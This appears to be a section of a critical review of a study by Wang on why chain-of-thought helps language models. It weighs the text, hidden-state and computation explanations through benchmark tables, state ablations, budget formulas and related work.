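| Task | Label | Leading family | Advantage |
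|---|---|---|---|
| Generated problems | Ordinary | Hidden states | 2.4 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | Ordinary | Hidden states | 1.9 |
| Generated problems | Constitutive | Text | 2.1 |
| HotpotQA | Constitutive | Text | 2.3 |
| Generated problems | Search-dominant | Computation | 3.2 |
| MATH | Search-dominant | Computation | 3.4 |
| Generated problems | Mixed | Split | 0.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | Mixed | Split | 0.6 |

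In the six settings where Wang expected one family to lead, that family led on all three models. The leads are small, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance.

### Settings that favour one family

The way Wang set up the tasks makes the pattern less surprising. On HotpotQA, retrieving evidence depended on a written plan, so text was bound to matter, because a model with a poor plan would have trouble getting the facts it needed. The MATH setting included ranking and search with a verifier, and methods like these make up much of the computation family. The setup also differed between the two versions of the generated digit-carrying problems. In the ordinary version the carries existed only in the hidden states, while in the constitutive version the model had to write them out for checking.

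Reusing the same templates in every setting shows that the leading family can change when the type of problem stays the same, which would be hard to explain if one family simply had better methods. But the experimenter made text or search important in these settings, so we can't tell from this comparison how important they are when a model answers a normal question with CoT.

The benchmarks don't have this advantage, because each appears under only one label. GSM8K-Platinum and MATH both contain mathematics problems, yet Wang labels the first ordinary and the second search-dominant. They also differ in difficulty, so the change from hidden states to computation could be due to difficulty, the verifier or some real difference in how models solve the problems. Running MATH without a verifier and GSM8K-Platinum with one would help separate these explanations.

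The labels also matter for Wang's main conclusion, that researchers should treat hidden states as the default object of study and text as a special case that needs to be demonstrated. Hidden states led in only one of the three kinds of setting that had a clear winner. Making them the default assumes that most reasoning resembles the ordinary tasks, but Wang didn't measure how common each kind of setting is. Wang calls the conclusion a working hypothesis, not a verdict for every task, which is more cautious than the paper's title.

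### Keeping the state and corrupting the text

Wang's more direct evidence comes from intervening on one candidate state, Z*, a pattern in the hidden states that different search methods agree on and that helps to predict the result early. On GSM8K-Platinum, a probe of Z* scored 0.70 at the end of the prompt and 0.84 just before the answer (guessing would score 0.5). Z* therefore already held some of the information before the model wrote any steps, and it became clearer as the model wrote them.

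According to Wang's summary, ablating Z* on GSM8K-Platinum lowered the score by 8.6 points more than a sham ablation did, and patching the correct Z* into failing runs restored 6.3 points more than a random patch. The figures for HotpotQA were 5.0 and 2.7. But the appendix lists these numbers simply as changes from ablation and patching. It also lists a separate "sham gap", which averages 3.4 points on GSM8K-Platinum and 1.6 on HotpotQA. If the sham gap is the real advantage over the sham, the evidence for this particular state is less than half as strong as the summary suggests.

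Either way, the models still solved most of the problems. Their best scores on GSM8K-Platinum were between 86% and 93%, and the loss was about nine points. They must have had other ways to reach the answer, or other states that carried the same information.

Wang then made the text and the state disagree. In one condition, the experimenter corrupts the written steps but preserves Z*. In the other, the experimenter preserves the steps but ablates Z*. The result is the difference

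contrast = accuracy(state kept, text corrupted) − accuracy(text kept, state ablated).

In the apple problem, the text in the first condition might contain "23 − 20 = 4" while the hidden states still represent 3. In the second, the text would contain the correct equation, but the representation of 3 would be removed. A positive contrast means that removing the representation does more damage than corrupting the text.

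The table gives averages over the three models, in points. The appendix lists how much corrupting the text lowers each model's score. If the contrast is a simple difference, subtraction gives the drop from ablating the state.

| Task | State kept, text corrupted | Text kept, state ablated | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, ordinary | −1.6 | −7.2 | +5.6 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | −2.0 | −6.9 | +4.9 |
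| Generated, constitutive | −5.7 | −4.3 | −1.4 |
| HotpotQA | −6.3 | −4.4 | −1.9 |

The two kinds of task differ mostly in the effect of corrupting the text, which lowered scores by about 2 points on GSM8K-Platinum and 6 on HotpotQA. Ablating the hidden state lowered scores somewhat on every task, so even where the text is required, the models seem to use both the text and the hidden state.

These numbers depend on how severely each condition interferes with the model. A corruption can be as mild as changing one digit or as severe as replacing every line, and Wang's tables don't show which is closer to what the models received. A more severe corruption or a weaker ablation could reduce the contrast on GSM8K-Platinum or reverse it.

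Preserving the state also preserves some of what the original text contributed. Hidden states copied out of a CoT run have the same problem. The contrast would show that the text was unnecessary only if the experimenter took Z* from a point before the model wrote the step.

### What counts as equal cost

To compare the families fairly, Wang gave them equal budgets, measured by

B = α₁N_tokens + α₂N_cache + α₃N_interventions + α₄N_verifier + α₅N_tools + α₆N_branches.

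Each N counts one kind of operation, such as tokens written, interventions on hidden states or calls to a verifier, and each α is the weight assigned to that kind of operation. The appendix doesn't give the α values, though Wang says the full code is available as supplementary material.

The weight the formula gives each intervention could change which method wins, since the leads are only about two points. Suppose a steered solution has 100 tokens and needs one intervention per token. If an intervention counts as a tenth of a token, the solution is equivalent to 110 tokens of plain text. If it counts as half a token, the solution is equivalent to 150, and the text method can write 40 more tokens for the same total. The formula also leaves out the work of finding a steering direction.

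Wang's budgets are hard to reconcile with ordinary CoT. Wang defines them as multiples of the compute used to answer directly, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 86.4% on GSM8K-Platinum with only 1.47 times that compute. The same model solved fewer than one in ten GSM8K problems when Mehrafarin and colleagues had it give only the number, and its CoT answers were about 200 times as long as its direct ones in Mehrafarin and Konstas's study. A solution of normal length should therefore use far more than 1.47 times the compute of a direct answer, unless the weights count writing far less than reading the question.

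The model may have written out its working in the "direct" runs too, as chat models often do when given only a question. Wang's experiment would then compare ways to improve a model that already uses CoT, and would be weaker evidence about why CoT beats direct prompting. The tables don't include the baseline accuracy, so we can't calculate how much of the usual gain from CoT each family reproduced.

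### Methods that mix the explanations

Each family represents one explanation only if its methods don't also rely on the others. The computation family most clearly fails to meet this condition. Taking the most common answer from several written solutions adds computation, but each solution may depend on its own text. The solutions are also independent, so they add parallel computation, not the serial computation in Wang's hypothesis. A verifier that chooses among them adds a judgement about which answer is right. The result on MATH shows that search and verification help with the chosen amount of computation, but not that the content of the steps is unimportant.

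Steering has a similar problem, because it can work by making a model write something useful. The single feature that starts step-by-step answers worked this way, and Wang's appendix doesn't report how much the steered models wrote. Wang acknowledges the problem when discussing earlier steering studies, saying that without matched budgets they show only that internal components influence the answer.

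The appendix also gives no confidence intervals. The MATH subset has 500 problems, and even if Wang used all of them for the test, a score of 57% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Comparing methods on the same problems is more precise, but how much more depends on how often the methods fail on the same problems. The appendix doesn't give the number of test problems for the other benchmarks. The results come from each model's best budget, and it isn't clear whether Wang chose that budget before or after seeing the test scores.

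### A text control from another group

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested the text and computation explanations separately. They rewrote correct solutions at several levels of detail. They also padded the shortest version with fluent text that contained no reasoning, which is the text control in the six-arm design. Across six models, padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with a more detailed solution of similar length than with the padded one.

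This is evidence against the idea that any additional text is enough. It is weaker evidence about serial computation, because the researchers supplied the text instead of letting the models generate it, so the padding, like a row of dots, added no serial depth.

Their other test used solutions the models wrote themselves. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same MATH problems and paired a shorter solution with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched. For 13 reasoning models, the longer solutions were 0.5 points less accurate on average (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 0). For five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they were 1.9 points more accurate (1.0 to 2.7). When the longer solution was the better one, its extra text was more likely to check a result, while restating or elaborating made no difference.

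Matching the plans removed a misleading effect of difficulty, since models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly. But it also excluded cases where writing more leads to a better plan. The models also chose when to write a check, so the checks may have been a sign of a good attempt as well as a cause of its success.

Wang and Reid leave open the possibility that something besides content matters. When they rewrote solutions to use more words for the same calculations, accuracy typically rose by 1 to 4 points, though many of the individual differences were uncertain. When they replaced all the numbers with placeholders, the wordier versions' advantage roughly tripled in the median case. The short versions had contained little except numbers, while the longer ones still described what to do with them. Wang and Reid note that such experiments may not be able to separate useful wording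 from useful computation.

### The same summary with different hidden states

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) came close to the other half of Wang's contrast in *MEMENTO*, keeping the text and changing the hidden states. They trained models to divide a long CoT into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The model then loses access to the block and continues from the summary. Normally, the model keeps the hidden-state information that attention stored during the writing of the summary, when the block was still visible.

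In a second version, the researchers kept the words of each summary but recomputed this stored information without the block. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The model therefore used more than the visible summary.

They also inserted a random five-digit code into a block and trained a probe to read it from later states. The probe identified 65% of the digits from the states stored with the summary, compared with 10% by guessing, even though the summary's text had nothing to do with the code. It still identified 27% from the states of the next summary, which had no access to the block.

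Accuracy may also have dropped because the model, which had trained with the original states, handled the recomputed ones badly even where no important information was missing. The test also had only 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each in the normal version and 8 with recomputed states. Still, the smaller group had 240 attempts in total, so random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain the 15-point drop.

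The result fits poorly with a strict version of the text explanation, in which the model reasons only with what the visible words convey. But the extra information in the hidden states came from text that the model had written and then lost access to, so the result doesn't show that the model could have done without writing.

### Whether the explanations exclude one another

Wang's hypotheses are about what *primarily* produces the gains, so more than one can be partly true. They also describe linked parts of one process. The written 3 produces a hidden state that helps produce the final 9, so it makes little sense to credit only the text or only the hidden state.

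Text acts through hidden states, so ablating the right state also blocks whatever the text contributed to it. Corrupting the text leaves intact any information that reached the state directly from the question. Ablating the state can therefore have a larger effect than corrupting the text, even when the text supplied much of the state's information.

*State over Tokens* treats the written tokens as a partial record. They contain the information needed for the next computation, but most of the computation in each pass is never written down. Different computations can also produce the same tokens. On this view, the text explanation covers what passes from one step to the next, and the internal-state explanation covers what happens within a step. The results from Kontonis and colleagues complicate this division, because attention also carries unwritten information forward between steps.

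The benefits of extra internal computation and written steps can also add up. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes a model that refines its hidden states with a second loop of computation before it produces output. A version also trained to write out its reasoning scored 2.7 to 26.9 points higher on five sets of results, and the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains from looping and writing. Some of that gain may come from the additional training, but if looping did the same job as writing, the combined gain would probably be smaller than the sum.
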